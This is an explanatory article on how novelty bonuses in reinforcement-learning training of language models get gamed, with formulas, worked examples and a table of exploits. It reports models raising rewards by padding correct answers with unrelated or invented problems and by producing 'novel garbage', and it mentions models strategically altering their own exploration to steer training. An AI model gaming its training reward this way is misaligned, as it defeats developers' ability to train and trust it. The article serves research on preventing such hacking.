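# Reward hacking under exploration bonuses: how rewards for novelty can degrade a language model's output, and how to prevent it

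## Exploration bonuses in language-model training and the two ways they fail

An exploration bonus is extra reward that a reinforcement-learning program receives for doing something it has rarely done before. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and the training procedure makes highly rated actions more likely. If the program only repeats its best-rated actions so far, its trainers can't learn whether a different action would rate higher, so researchers have long rewarded novelty as well as success. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) places today's bonuses for language models in that older line of work, which includes schemes that count a program's visits to each situation and give more reward for the rarely visited ones.

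An exploration bonus rewards a large language model for producing novel text, which is much easier to produce than good text. The model can earn the bonus with strange or wrong answers. It can also stay so random that training never settles on good ones. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from open models with a few billion parameters, which researchers trained in 2025 and 2026 on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to the largest commercial systems.

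### How reinforcement trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text, until it draws a marker that ends the response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning in their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. They point out that all the randomness is in the policy, since appending a given token always produces the same next state. Responses to the same prompt therefore differ only because the policy spreads its probability over several tokens, and they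 become less varied when it concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

In each round of training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. A scoring rule gives each response a task reward, which measures how well it does what the trainer wants. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with the known solution, typically awarding 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then calculates each response's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the others. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of better responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. The next round samples from the adjusted policy.

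The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step. Its average first-try score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For reasoning tasks, they scored answers with fixed rules rather than learned reward models, which are neural networks that predict how good a response is, because such models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way that does not serve the goal the score stands for.

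DeepSeek computes advantages with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and most of the experiments on exploration bonuses use GRPO or a close variant. For a group of n responses to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Take four responses, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right response gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

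The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes of GRPO in general. The figures here use the formula written out in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, four. Many statistics packages divide by three instead, which gives advantages of about +0.87 and −0.87.

As a side effect, dividing by the spread produces larger advantages in groups where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In a group with three right answers and one wrong, the right ones get about +0.58 each and the wrong one about −1.73. A lone correct answer among sixteen gets nearly +3.9. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from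 the group. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem. The advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group, so anything that makes those rewards differ, including a bonus, changes what the policy learns, even if it is unrelated to the task.

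### Measuring surprise, randomness and success

Most bonuses, and most complaints about them, rest on a few quantities.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats.

Perplexity applies the same idea to a whole text by taking the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 0.69 and 2.08 nats, the average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. High perplexity means only that the model assigned the text a low probability per token, so a brilliant unfamiliar argument and a string of gibberish can both have it.

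Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens the model might produce next, weighted by their probabilities. It does not depend on which token is then drawn. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06 nats. A drawn token can have high surprisal even when entropy is low. In the second example, drawing the rare token gives a surprisal of 4.6 nats. Training logs usually report entropy averaged over all the tokens in a batch.

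For success the usual measures are pass@1, the chance that one sampled response is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k is. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, give the standard way of estimating pass@k from n samples of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the group of four above, pass@1 is 0.5. Only one of the six possible pairs consists of two wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6.

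Pass@k can distinguish between models that have the same pass@1. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. With 64 attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%. The second model also has more to gain from further training, because its samples include correct solutions to every problem, which training can reinforce. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes, because the checker checks only final answers. However, Deng and colleagues inspected a random sample of outputs by hand and found valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers.

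### Entropy collapse

RLVR tends to push models towards the consistent profile. Suppose two methods both solve a problem and the policy uses one of them nine times in ten. Most of the correct samples will use the favoured method, so it gets most of the reinforcement and becomes even more common. A method with a probability of 1% is missing from about 85% of groups of sixteen samples, and training cannot reinforce it in those groups.

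Researchers call the result entropy collapse. Entropy falls sharply early in training, and the policy then tries few alternatives. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) documented this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, where they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steeply at first and then levelled off. In a second run, they added a term to the objective that kept the model's entropy near the level measured before training, and this run ended with higher accuracy. Their theory and experiments both identify tokens with positive advantages, the ones training makes more likely, as the main cause of the collapse.

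Deng and colleagues saw what looks like the same narrowing in a model's outputs. They compared a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version given further reinforcement learning, allowing each up to 640 attempts at 60 AIME problems. The extra training is known to raise pass@1, but here it did not improve pass@k. The answers also became markedly less varied, and there were more problems that the model never solved.

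Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, only delays entropy collapse, according to *STARE* (2026). *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) traces the early alternatives, a reward for entropy or a penalty for drifting from a reference model, to classical reinforcement learning. Some remedies need no extra reward. GRPO limits how far a single update can move a token's probability, and when Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy rose instead of collapsing.

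It is not settled how much harm an entropy collapse does. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, ran six training methods once each on Qwen models of three and seven billion parameters, and found that the methods' accuracy ranking did not match their entropy ranking. One method drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its seven-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set. Failed responses had higher entropy than successful ones under every method and at both sizes. A fall in entropy can therefore mean that the policy has stopped making certain mistakes. It can also mean that the policy has lost correct ways of solving a problem, and Yu and colleagues found some loss of that kind in every trained model they could assess. Jin and colleagues also report that the link between entropy and benchmark scores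 varies greatly between tasks. Low entropy is a weak argument for a bonus on its own, and a better one when pass@k is also stagnant or falling.

### Adding a bonus

In its simplest form an exploration bonus is one more term in the reward:

total reward = task reward + weight × bonus

The weight sets how much novelty counts relative to the task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a simple case, a model that answers questions by looking up paragraphs. The task reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The bonus was 1 if no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs, and its weight was 0.1. A right answer therefore earned 1.1 if the set was new and 1.0 if it was not, while a wrong answer earned 0.1 or 0. On one group of test questions, the model trained with the bonus solved four that the untrained model could not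 and failed three that the untrained model could solve, a net gain of one. Training on the task reward alone produced a larger gain. The paper suggests that the bonus had little to add because the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem.

A useless bonus is a mild outcome. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, whose own curiosity-based method pays for a response's average surprisal, warn that simply adding such a bonus to the reward can go wrong in two ways. The policy may learn to produce "high-perplexity but low-quality or inaccurate responses", which they class as reward hacking. Or it may over-explore, so that it never converges on stable, good output. ("Exploration hacking", which Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, study, is something else: a model strategically altering its own exploration to influence the outcome of its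 training.)

Reward hacking happens when the policy finds easy ways to score as novel. The bonus is meant to reward new ways of solving problems, but it rewards whatever the novelty measure registers, and odd wording or a nonsensical digression may register as strongly as a new idea. In the paragraph-retrieval case, a wrong answer reached by a new route received a higher reward than one reached by a familiar route. Hard problems make this worse. When every response in a GRPO group is wrong, the task reward is the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantages, so novelty alone determines which wrong answers training reinforces. Punjwani and Goldblum ran into this problem when training models of up to four billion parameters on mathematics, with a bonus based on how unfamiliar a response's internal representation was. When they gave the bonus to all responses, right or wrong, training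 became unstable because a model could raise its reward by generating what they call "novel garbage".

A model can over-explore without producing garbage. Early in training, when the policy has found few correct solutions, pressure towards variety can be worth its drawbacks. Later the policy should commit to what works, but an unchanged bonus keeps rewarding it for variety. With a surprisal bonus, for example, a good solution earns less bonus as it becomes more probable, so the bonus works against the learning that the task reward encourages.

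Dai and colleagues observed this in Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. With the bonus at a constant weight throughout, entropy kept fluctuating. The model averaged 48.2% across four mathematics benchmarks, the same as GRPO with no bonus, and its pass@16 on AIME 2024 was slightly lower, at 39.0% against 41.9%. Another run had the same early phase but dropped the bonus later, and it averaged 50.6%. The bonus late in training is therefore the likely cause of the difference, although a gap of 2.4 points on one small model is modest evidence.

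The two failures need different fixes. If the policy earns the bonus with novel but worthless text, the trainer has to change what the bonus rewards or which responses can receive it. Removing the bonus halfway through training does not undo the garbage that the policy has already learned to write. If the policy over-explores, the trainer has to weaken the bonus or end it in time. A better measure of novelty may not help, since even worthwhile variety can keep a policy from settling on its best responses. The symptoms also differ. A policy that hacks the bonus can show a rising total reward while its answers get worse, and its bad habits may become consistent. An over-exploring policy can write sensible responses but vary too much to be right as often as it could be.

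Reward hacking can itself keep training from settling, at least where the bonus is surprisal under the current policy. Once the policy has learned to produce one kind of odd text, that text is no longer improbable and its bonus shrinks. To keep earning the bonus, the policy has to move on to another kind.

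## Choosing a measure of novelty, and how a model can inflate it

A program has difficulty checking directly whether a response contains a new idea, so it measures something that tends to accompany new ideas, such as improbable wording or a final answer that no other sample reached. Anyone choosing a measure therefore needs to know what it normally detects and how easily a model could raise it without exploring.

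### Average surprisal

The simplest measure comes from the policy itself, which already assigns a probability to every token it writes. For a response of T tokens, o₁ to o_T, the bonus that Dai and colleagues use is

bonus = −(1/T) × Σₜ log π(oₜ | prompt, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where π is the policy and the sum runs over all the tokens. This is the response's average surprisal, the logarithm of its perplexity.

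A high value should mean that the policy reached its answer in an unusual way. A wrong answer also earns a smaller bonus if the policy gave it a high probability. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised update, training therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly than hesitant ones, and favours unfamiliar correct answers over familiar ones. A bonus for token entropy cannot make these distinctions, because the entropy at each step is the same whichever token the policy draws.

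In their experiments, correct responses had lower perplexity than wrong ones early in a plain GRPO run, but the gap closed as training went on. With the bonus, the gap remained, which makes a model's confidence more useful as a sign that it is right. The gap also means that wrong answers had higher surprisal on average, and so a larger bonus before any cap.

The easiest way for a model to raise its average surprisal per token is to add unpredictable padding. Suppose a correct solution has 400 tokens averaging 0.3 nats each, or 120 nats in all. If the model appends 100 tokens averaging 3 nats each, the total rises to 420 nats and the average to 420 / 500 = 0.84. The bonus nearly triples and perplexity rises from 1.35 to 2.32, although the solution itself hasn't changed. Dividing by length stops the model from earning more by adding text as predictable as the rest, but not by adding less predictable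 text.

Dai and colleagues predict this kind of hacking but don't demonstrate it. How long it could last depends partly on which model supplies the probabilities. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) calculates its novelty bonus with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so an odd phrase would stay novel however often the policy repeated it. If the bonus used the current policy's probabilities instead, a fixed phrase would become less novel with repetition, but random text would keep earning the bonus. Researchers encountered that problem long before they trained language models with novelty bonuses.

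### The noisy television

One way to make a game-playing program curious is to have a second network predict what the program will see next, and to reward the program when the prediction is wrong. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested this in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, with no other reward. One version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. A program that seeks unpredictable screens therefore keeps breaking bricks, and it avoids losing because a restart brings back a familiar screen.

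The method fails when the unpredictable thing is meaningless. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example, which it credits to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, of a program watching a television that shows white noise. The program can never learn to predict the next frame, so it keeps earning a reward for watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) dates the problem to Schmidhuber's work in 1991.

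Burda and colleagues put a version of the television in a three-dimensional maze and let the program change the picture. The television drastically slowed learning, although some programs eventually recovered. The researchers concluded that a program can reward itself without making progress if it is the source of the randomness.

A language model is always in that position, with its own sampling as the source of randomness instead of the television. Suppose the policy learns to end every solution with 100 tokens drawn at random from 20 equally likely ones. Each has a surprisal of ln 20, or about 3 nats, as in the padding example. This surprisal doesn't fall even when the policy has learned the habit perfectly, because nothing determines which of the 20 tokens comes next.

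Some remedies from earlier research carry over to text better than others. One is to predict only the features of the scene that the program's actions can affect. The program then ignores an ordinary noisy television, but not one it can operate with a remote control. Another remedy, which also goes back to 1991, rewards a fall in prediction error rather than the error itself. The program then gets no reward for watching white noise, because its predictions never improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops this idea, but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

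### Shared phrases

Instead of asking how probable a response was, a trainer can compare it with the other responses to the same prompt. The crudest comparison counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Punjwani and Goldblum measure variety with runs of four:

distinct-4 = different 4-grams in the group / all 4-grams in the group

A group of responses scores 1 if no 4-gram occurs twice, while four identical copies of a response with no repeated 4-grams score 1/4. Another common measure, self-BLEU, scores how much of each response's wording also occurs in the others, so a lower value means more variety.

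N-gram measures of novelty are meant to detect a policy that keeps writing the same thing, but the policy can most easily raise its score by rewording what it repeats. "70 minus 30 is 40" and "take 30 from 70, leaving 40" have no 4-gram in common, so the pair gets a perfect score even though both describe the same calculation. Strings of random words score equally well.

Punjwani and Goldblum warn about rewording, and their results show that this score can rise without any improvement in accuracy. When they added a novelty bonus to an ordinary training run of Qwen3-1.7B, distinct-4 rose from 0.308 to 0.342 on competition problems, while average mathematics accuracy slipped from 45.6% to 45.1%. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger mismatch on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A method that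 favours unlikely responses scored 0.86 on distinct-4, compared with 0.32 for plain GRPO, but its pass@10 was 80.4%, compared with 87.9%. Neither method rewarded n-gram variety itself, so these results don't show that a model hacked the score.

### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A trainer can embed every response in a group and reward the policy when the average distance between pairs of embeddings is large. Two wordings of one calculation should have nearly the same embedding, so the policy gains much less reward by rewording.

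The average distance between responses can be high even when some of them are duplicates. If distance is defined as one minus the cosine similarity, it is 0 when two embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Four responses at right angles to one another then have an average distance of 1. If instead two responses are identical, and the other two are identical to each other but opposite to the first two, four of the six pairs are at distance 2 and the other two are at distance 0, so the average is 1.33. This is the highest average possible for four responses, even though the set contains only two ideas.

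Chen and colleagues tested this by training models to recommend a city to visit, then sampling each model 100 times. The model trained on the task reward alone recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. The model trained with a bonus for average distance chose New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and Budapest or Barcelona the other 15 times. Chen and colleagues attribute the concentration on two cities to the weakness just described.

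Their own method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), replaces the average with a determinant. It arranges the similarities between k responses in a k-by-k matrix, L, and calculates det(L), which is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two responses with similarity s, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and s elsewhere, so

det(L) = 1 − s²

For two responses, the determinant of their similarity matrix is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a larger group, a single pair of duplicates makes the determinant zero, however different the other responses are. A group that forms two tight clusters therefore scores close to zero, because the responses within each cluster are nearly duplicates.

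The training objective adds up the task rewards of the group and then adds α × log det(L), where α is the weight of the bonus. Near-duplicates cause trouble here, because the logarithm of a number close to zero is a huge negative number that can swamp the task reward. DQO avoids this by adding the identity matrix, I, before taking the determinant. For two responses, det(L + I) = 4 − s², and its logarithm varies only between 1.10 for duplicates and 1.39 for unrelated responses. To decide how much each response deserves, DQO compares the determinant with and without it:

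bonus for response i = log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

where L₋ᵢ is the matrix without response i. This bonus is never negative and never exceeds log(1 + k).

The amount of identity matrix added matters. When Chen and colleagues added a tenth of the full amount in a run on general instructions, distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average score from a reward model fell from 6.56 to 3.44. With the full amount, the city model recommended 11 different cities, but Budapest, Chiang Mai and New Orleans made up 86 of its 100 answers, so the improvement over average distance was limited.

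### Correct answers with something extra

The determinant did not stop the policy from padding its answers. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with a task reward that depended only on the final answer. The policy learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which raised the diversity score.

In their example, the prompt is to find how many coins Gretchen has in total if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver ones. The response calculates that she has 40 silver coins and gives the correct answer, 110, after the marker specified in the prompt. It then adds an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of 5¹ + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵ and begins to solve it, which moves the response's embedding away from those of the other answers about Gretchen's coins.

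Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the response's, so that off-topic text would reduce the bonus. The policy learned to add text that looked relevant. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks over five days at the office, it correctly answered five. It then made up and solved another problem about Bobby's dog, which is on a diet and needs a two-minute walk for every meal.

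The evidence for each hack is a single response, with no rate reported, so it is unclear how common the behaviour was. But the examples show that giving the bonus only to correct answers does not prevent these hacks, because both answers were correct. The hacks were possible because the task reward depended only on the final answer, while the bonus depended on everything the model wrote. A trainer could delete whatever follows the answer before measuring novelty. This would have removed the digression in both examples, but a model might then put its digression before the answer.

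Chen and colleagues report that the hacking did not occur when they used a reward model that rates the whole response, and they used one in their main GSM8K experiments. But RLVR then loses its protection against hacking of the reward model itself.

Comparing responses with earlier ones would solve only part of the problem. *ExTra* (2026) stores embeddings of past responses to each prompt and rewards correct responses whose embeddings differ from the stored ones. If the policy repeated a digression, the stored embeddings would soon include it and the bonus would shrink, but a policy that wrote a different digression each time could still earn the bonus.

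### Counting responses and answers

The classical way to reward rarity is to count how many times a program has tried something and make the bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the count. The bonus after the fourth try is then half what it was after the first, and after the hundredth it is a tenth. But two long responses are almost never identical, so counting exact texts would treat nearly every response as new. Responses that are similar enough therefore have to share a count.

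Dai and colleagues tried to do this with SimHash. They took the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates its next-token probabilities, and combined them into one list of numbers for each response. They multiplied that list by a random matrix and kept only the signs of the results. With k signs, a response can fall into one of 2ᵏ patterns, or cells, and the bonus depended on how many earlier responses had fallen into the same cell.

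Most responses fell in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that a single list of numbers describes a long chain of reasoning poorly. This problem is the opposite of padding, because the measure misses differences that matter, so a new solution method earns about as little as a familiar one. Under the formula, text strange enough to land in an empty cell would earn the full bonus, but they do not report seeing this exploit.

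Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers instead. This is practical because mathematics problems attract relatively few answers. Even with a large number of samples, their starting models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. If the policy has given answer a to question x a total of N(x, a) times, the bonus is

bonus = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

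A bonus for new answers is meant to reward new reasoning, but the easiest way for a model to earn it is to keep the same reasoning and write a different number at the end. Song and colleagues anticipated this and excluded the final answer's tokens from the policy update "to prevent bonus hacking", so the bonus can reinforce only the reasoning that led to the answer.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, models of seven and eight billion parameters solved more of the training questions with the plain bonus than with GRPO alone, but did not consistently do better on test questions. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus kept sending the policy back to wrong answers. A second try can be informative in classical problems, where rewards are noisy, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time. The bonus still gives that answer half the maximum reward for novelty on its fourth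 appearance.

Song and colleagues got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus on its first three appearances, none on its fourth and a negative bonus after that. Correct answers become common, so the rule would eventually penalise them too. The researchers therefore set the bonus to zero whenever every response in the group is correct. This version consistently improved test results across their models and datasets.

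A bonus based on historical counts does not guarantee variety within a group of responses. As Song and colleagues point out, a policy could maximise the bonus by giving the same rare answer in every response. They also tried penalising each response according to how many others in its group gave the same answer, but a policy could then cycle through the same few wrong answers forever. Both failures are hypothetical. In their experiments, the penalty increased variety on unsolved questions, where the policy still needed it. Eight attempts at these questions produced 5.4 different answers on average, against 4.8 with plain GRPO. The penalty made no difference on solved questions.

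A bonus based on counting answers cannot be adjusted to reward a new way of reaching a known result, because two different proofs that end in the same number count as the same answer.

### Novelty in hidden states

Hidden states may contain more information about a response than its final answer or an outside encoder's embedding. Punjwani and Goldblum use them with a technique called random network distillation (RND), which involves two small networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it converts each input into arbitrary but fixed numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the inputs it has seen. Its error is small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. For each layer of the language model that they monitor, they calculate

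error = ‖f*(h) − f(h)‖ / √d

where h is the layer's hidden state averaged over the response, f* is the fixed network, f is the learning one and d is the number of outputs. The bonus is the average over three layers, at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the model's depth.

RND avoids the original noisy television problem because the learning network predicts an output that depends only on the input, never a random event. But a policy can keep the prediction error high by continually moving to text the network has not seen, including a nearly endless supply of nonsense. Punjwani and Goldblum were using RND when they observed models earning reward with "novel garbage".

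Restricting the bonus to correct answers prevented that but did not make the bonus useful. Adding this restricted bonus to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points in all three models trained. Scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following fell below those of the starting models. The losses were modest, but a correctness check on mathematics problems cannot detect damage to other abilities.

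Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, avoid the extra networks. Their method, RepExp, averages the last layer's hidden states over the response, compresses the result to 512 numbers and calculates a quantity that statisticians call a leverage score:

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here h is the response's list of numbers, the sum runs over all responses in the group, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high when few other responses point in the same direction as h. Suppose λ is 1 and there are four responses, three described by (1, 0) and one by (0, 1). The matrix Σ then has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of the three similar responses scores 1/4, and the fourth scores 1/2. Because Σ includes the response's own numbers, the score is always below 1.

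The results are among the more encouraging for any bonus. On AIME 2024, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RepExp solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained one did with 256. With many attempts, the RepExp model also kept up with the starting model, while the GRPO-trained model fell behind it. These gains would be unlikely if the model had earned its bonus mainly by writing nonsense.

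RepExp may also be vulnerable to padding, though. An appended problem about Bobby's dog would shift the average hidden state much as it shifts an embedding. Using only the last token's hidden state would probably make the problem worse, because a strange final line would be enough to raise the score. When Tuyls and colleagues used the score for its intended purpose, selecting varied responses from a large pool, averaging over all the tokens required less than half as many samples to find correct answers as using only the last token.

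### Disagreement among value estimates

Some training methods use a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a partly written response will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, each trained on its own random subset of the data. The bonus for each token is the standard deviation of their predictions:

bonus = std(V₁, …, V_K)

where V₁ to V_K are the predictions of the K heads. If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.22. If all four predict 0.5, it is zero. The heads should agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little.

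This measure has an advantage over surprisal. If the outcome really is a coin toss, the critic's heads will all predict 0.5 once they have enough data, and the bonus disappears. Random padding should therefore stop earning the bonus once the critic has seen enough of it. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, average disagreement fell steadily during training and was higher on problems from outside the training set. Both results fit the idea that disagreement reflects a lack of data.

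Disagreement among the heads does not show that the missing data would be worth having. A model can probably make the heads disagree most easily by writing something unlike anything in their training data, where their predictions differ arbitrarily. Dai and colleagues prove that disagreement behaves like a classical count, but only if rewards are a linear function of fixed features, which is a poor description of a language model. They report modest accuracy gains with four or more heads, and no hacking.

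### Names in short stories

Stories have no final answer to count, so researchers have to decide what should vary. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward variety in genre, style, tone and named entities, such as characters and places. They use word overlap and embedding distance only to evaluate the result, because models can hack those measures when they are part of the reward.

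Their score for names depends on how many of the other stories in the group use the same ones. In its basic form, for a story with a set of names Q in a group of G stories, it is

score = (1 − average over Q of (g − 1)/(G − 1))ʰ

where g is the number of stories that contain a given name, and h controls how sharply the score falls. Take a story with four names, two of them unique and two that occur in every story. With h = 1, it scores 0.5. The cheapest improvement is to mention 12 more invented names. Two names out of 16 are now common, so the score rises to 0.875, although the familiar characters are still there.

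Solati Dehkordi and Lampos foresaw this and limited the number of names the average can use to the number that the original model typically includes in a story. If that number is four, the sum for the common names is divided by four however many other names the story contains, so the score stays at 0.5. A story with no names gets the average score of the other stories, so leaving names out isn't specially rewarded either. After training, the stories were also further apart in embedding space. This is better evidence of real variety than a rise in the rewarded scores, because embedding distance was not part of the reward and the policy had no incentive to inflate it.

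### Comparing the measures

None of these measures is safe in every setting, and the choice of measure may matter less than the conditions under which the model can earn the bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum compared three measures on Qwen3-1.7B. They gave the bonus only to a separate exploring model, then trained the final model on that model's correct solutions after filtering them. Average accuracy was 48.9% with RND, 48.1% with a leverage-type score, 47.4% with distance from recent correct responses, and 45.6% with ordinary training without a bonus. The three measures' results differed less from one another than from the result without a bonus, although the comparison covers only one small model.

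The table separates exploits that researchers observed in a trained model from those that they only predicted, or that follow from the formula.

| Measure | Cheap way to raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | Append improbable text | Predicted by Dai and colleagues in general terms; the padding example follows from the formula |
| n-gram dissimilarity | Reword the same solution | Predicted by Punjwani and Goldblum |
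| Average embedding distance | Divide responses between two clusters | Observed by Chen and colleagues |
| Determinant of similarities | Answer correctly, then add an unrelated problem | Observed by Chen and colleagues |
| Determinant multiplied by similarity to the prompt | Answer correctly, then add a problem that looks related | Observed by Chen and colleagues |
| Counts of hashed responses | Write text strange enough to reach an empty cell | Predicted from the formula; Dai and colleagues observed the opposite failure, with most responses in the same or neighbouring cells |
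| Counts of final answers | Keep the reasoning and change the answer | Predicted by Song and colleagues |
| Repeated answers within a group | Cycle through the same few wrong answers | Predicted by Song and colleagues |
| RND prediction error | Write unfamiliar nonsense | Observed by Punjwani and Goldblum when wrong answers could earn the bonus |
| Leverage score on hidden states | Add content that no other response contains | Predicted from the formula |
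| Disagreement among value estimates | Write text unlike the critic's training data | Predicted from the formula |
| Variety of named entities | Fill the story with invented names | Predicted by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos |

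## Weighing the bonus against the task reward

A model can inflate most novelty measures, but it often has to give up some task reward to do so. The weight of the bonus determines whether that exchange raises its total reward. Suppose one response is wrong but novel and another is correct but ordinary. With weight w, the wrong response earns more in total if

w × (b_novel − b_ordinary) > r_correct − r_wrong

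where b is a response's bonus and r its task reward. In words, the weighted difference in novelty has to exceed the difference in task reward.

In the paragraph-retrieval experiment, a wrong answer could not overtake a right one, because the bonus was weighted by 0.1 and never added more than a tenth of the reward for being right. The same weight can be dangerous with a different bonus. Suppose a correct solution has an average surprisal of 0.3 nats, and a wrong one made of tokens drawn evenly from 20 candidates averages 3 nats. The difference is 2.7, so any weight above 0.37 gives the wrong solution a higher total reward. If the model draws evenly from 100,000 tokens, the average is 11.5 nats, and a weight of 0.09 is enough. To choose a safe weight, the trainer therefore needs to know how far apart two bonuses can be.

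The scale of the task reward matters just as much. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a bonus needs twice the weight to reverse that gap than it would with a gap of 1. Partial credit creates smaller gaps. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the requested format and 0 for anything else. If a trainer added a bonus to that reward, a novel response that ignores the format would score higher than an ordinary wrong answer that follows it once their weighted bonuses differed by more than 0.1.

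If two responses have the same task reward, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and any positive weight on the bonus gives the more novel one a higher total reward. A small weight therefore did not rule out correct answers with irrelevant text appended, because a check of the final answer gave them the same reward as answers without it. Prompts on which every answer is wrong are a special problem for the same reason, since the answers tie on task reward and only the bonus separates them.

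### Why hard prompts are most exposed

The condition above compares two finished responses, but training favours whatever earns more on average. Suppose an honest attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, for a task reward of 1. If the policy writes unfamiliar nonsense instead, it gives up an average of only p. Nonsense then has the higher expected reward when

w × (b_novel − b_ordinary) > p

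The weighted difference has to exceed 0.8 on a prompt the policy solves 80% of the time, but only 0.02 on one it solves 2% of the time. With the surprisals above, a weight of 0.01 would be enough in the second case.

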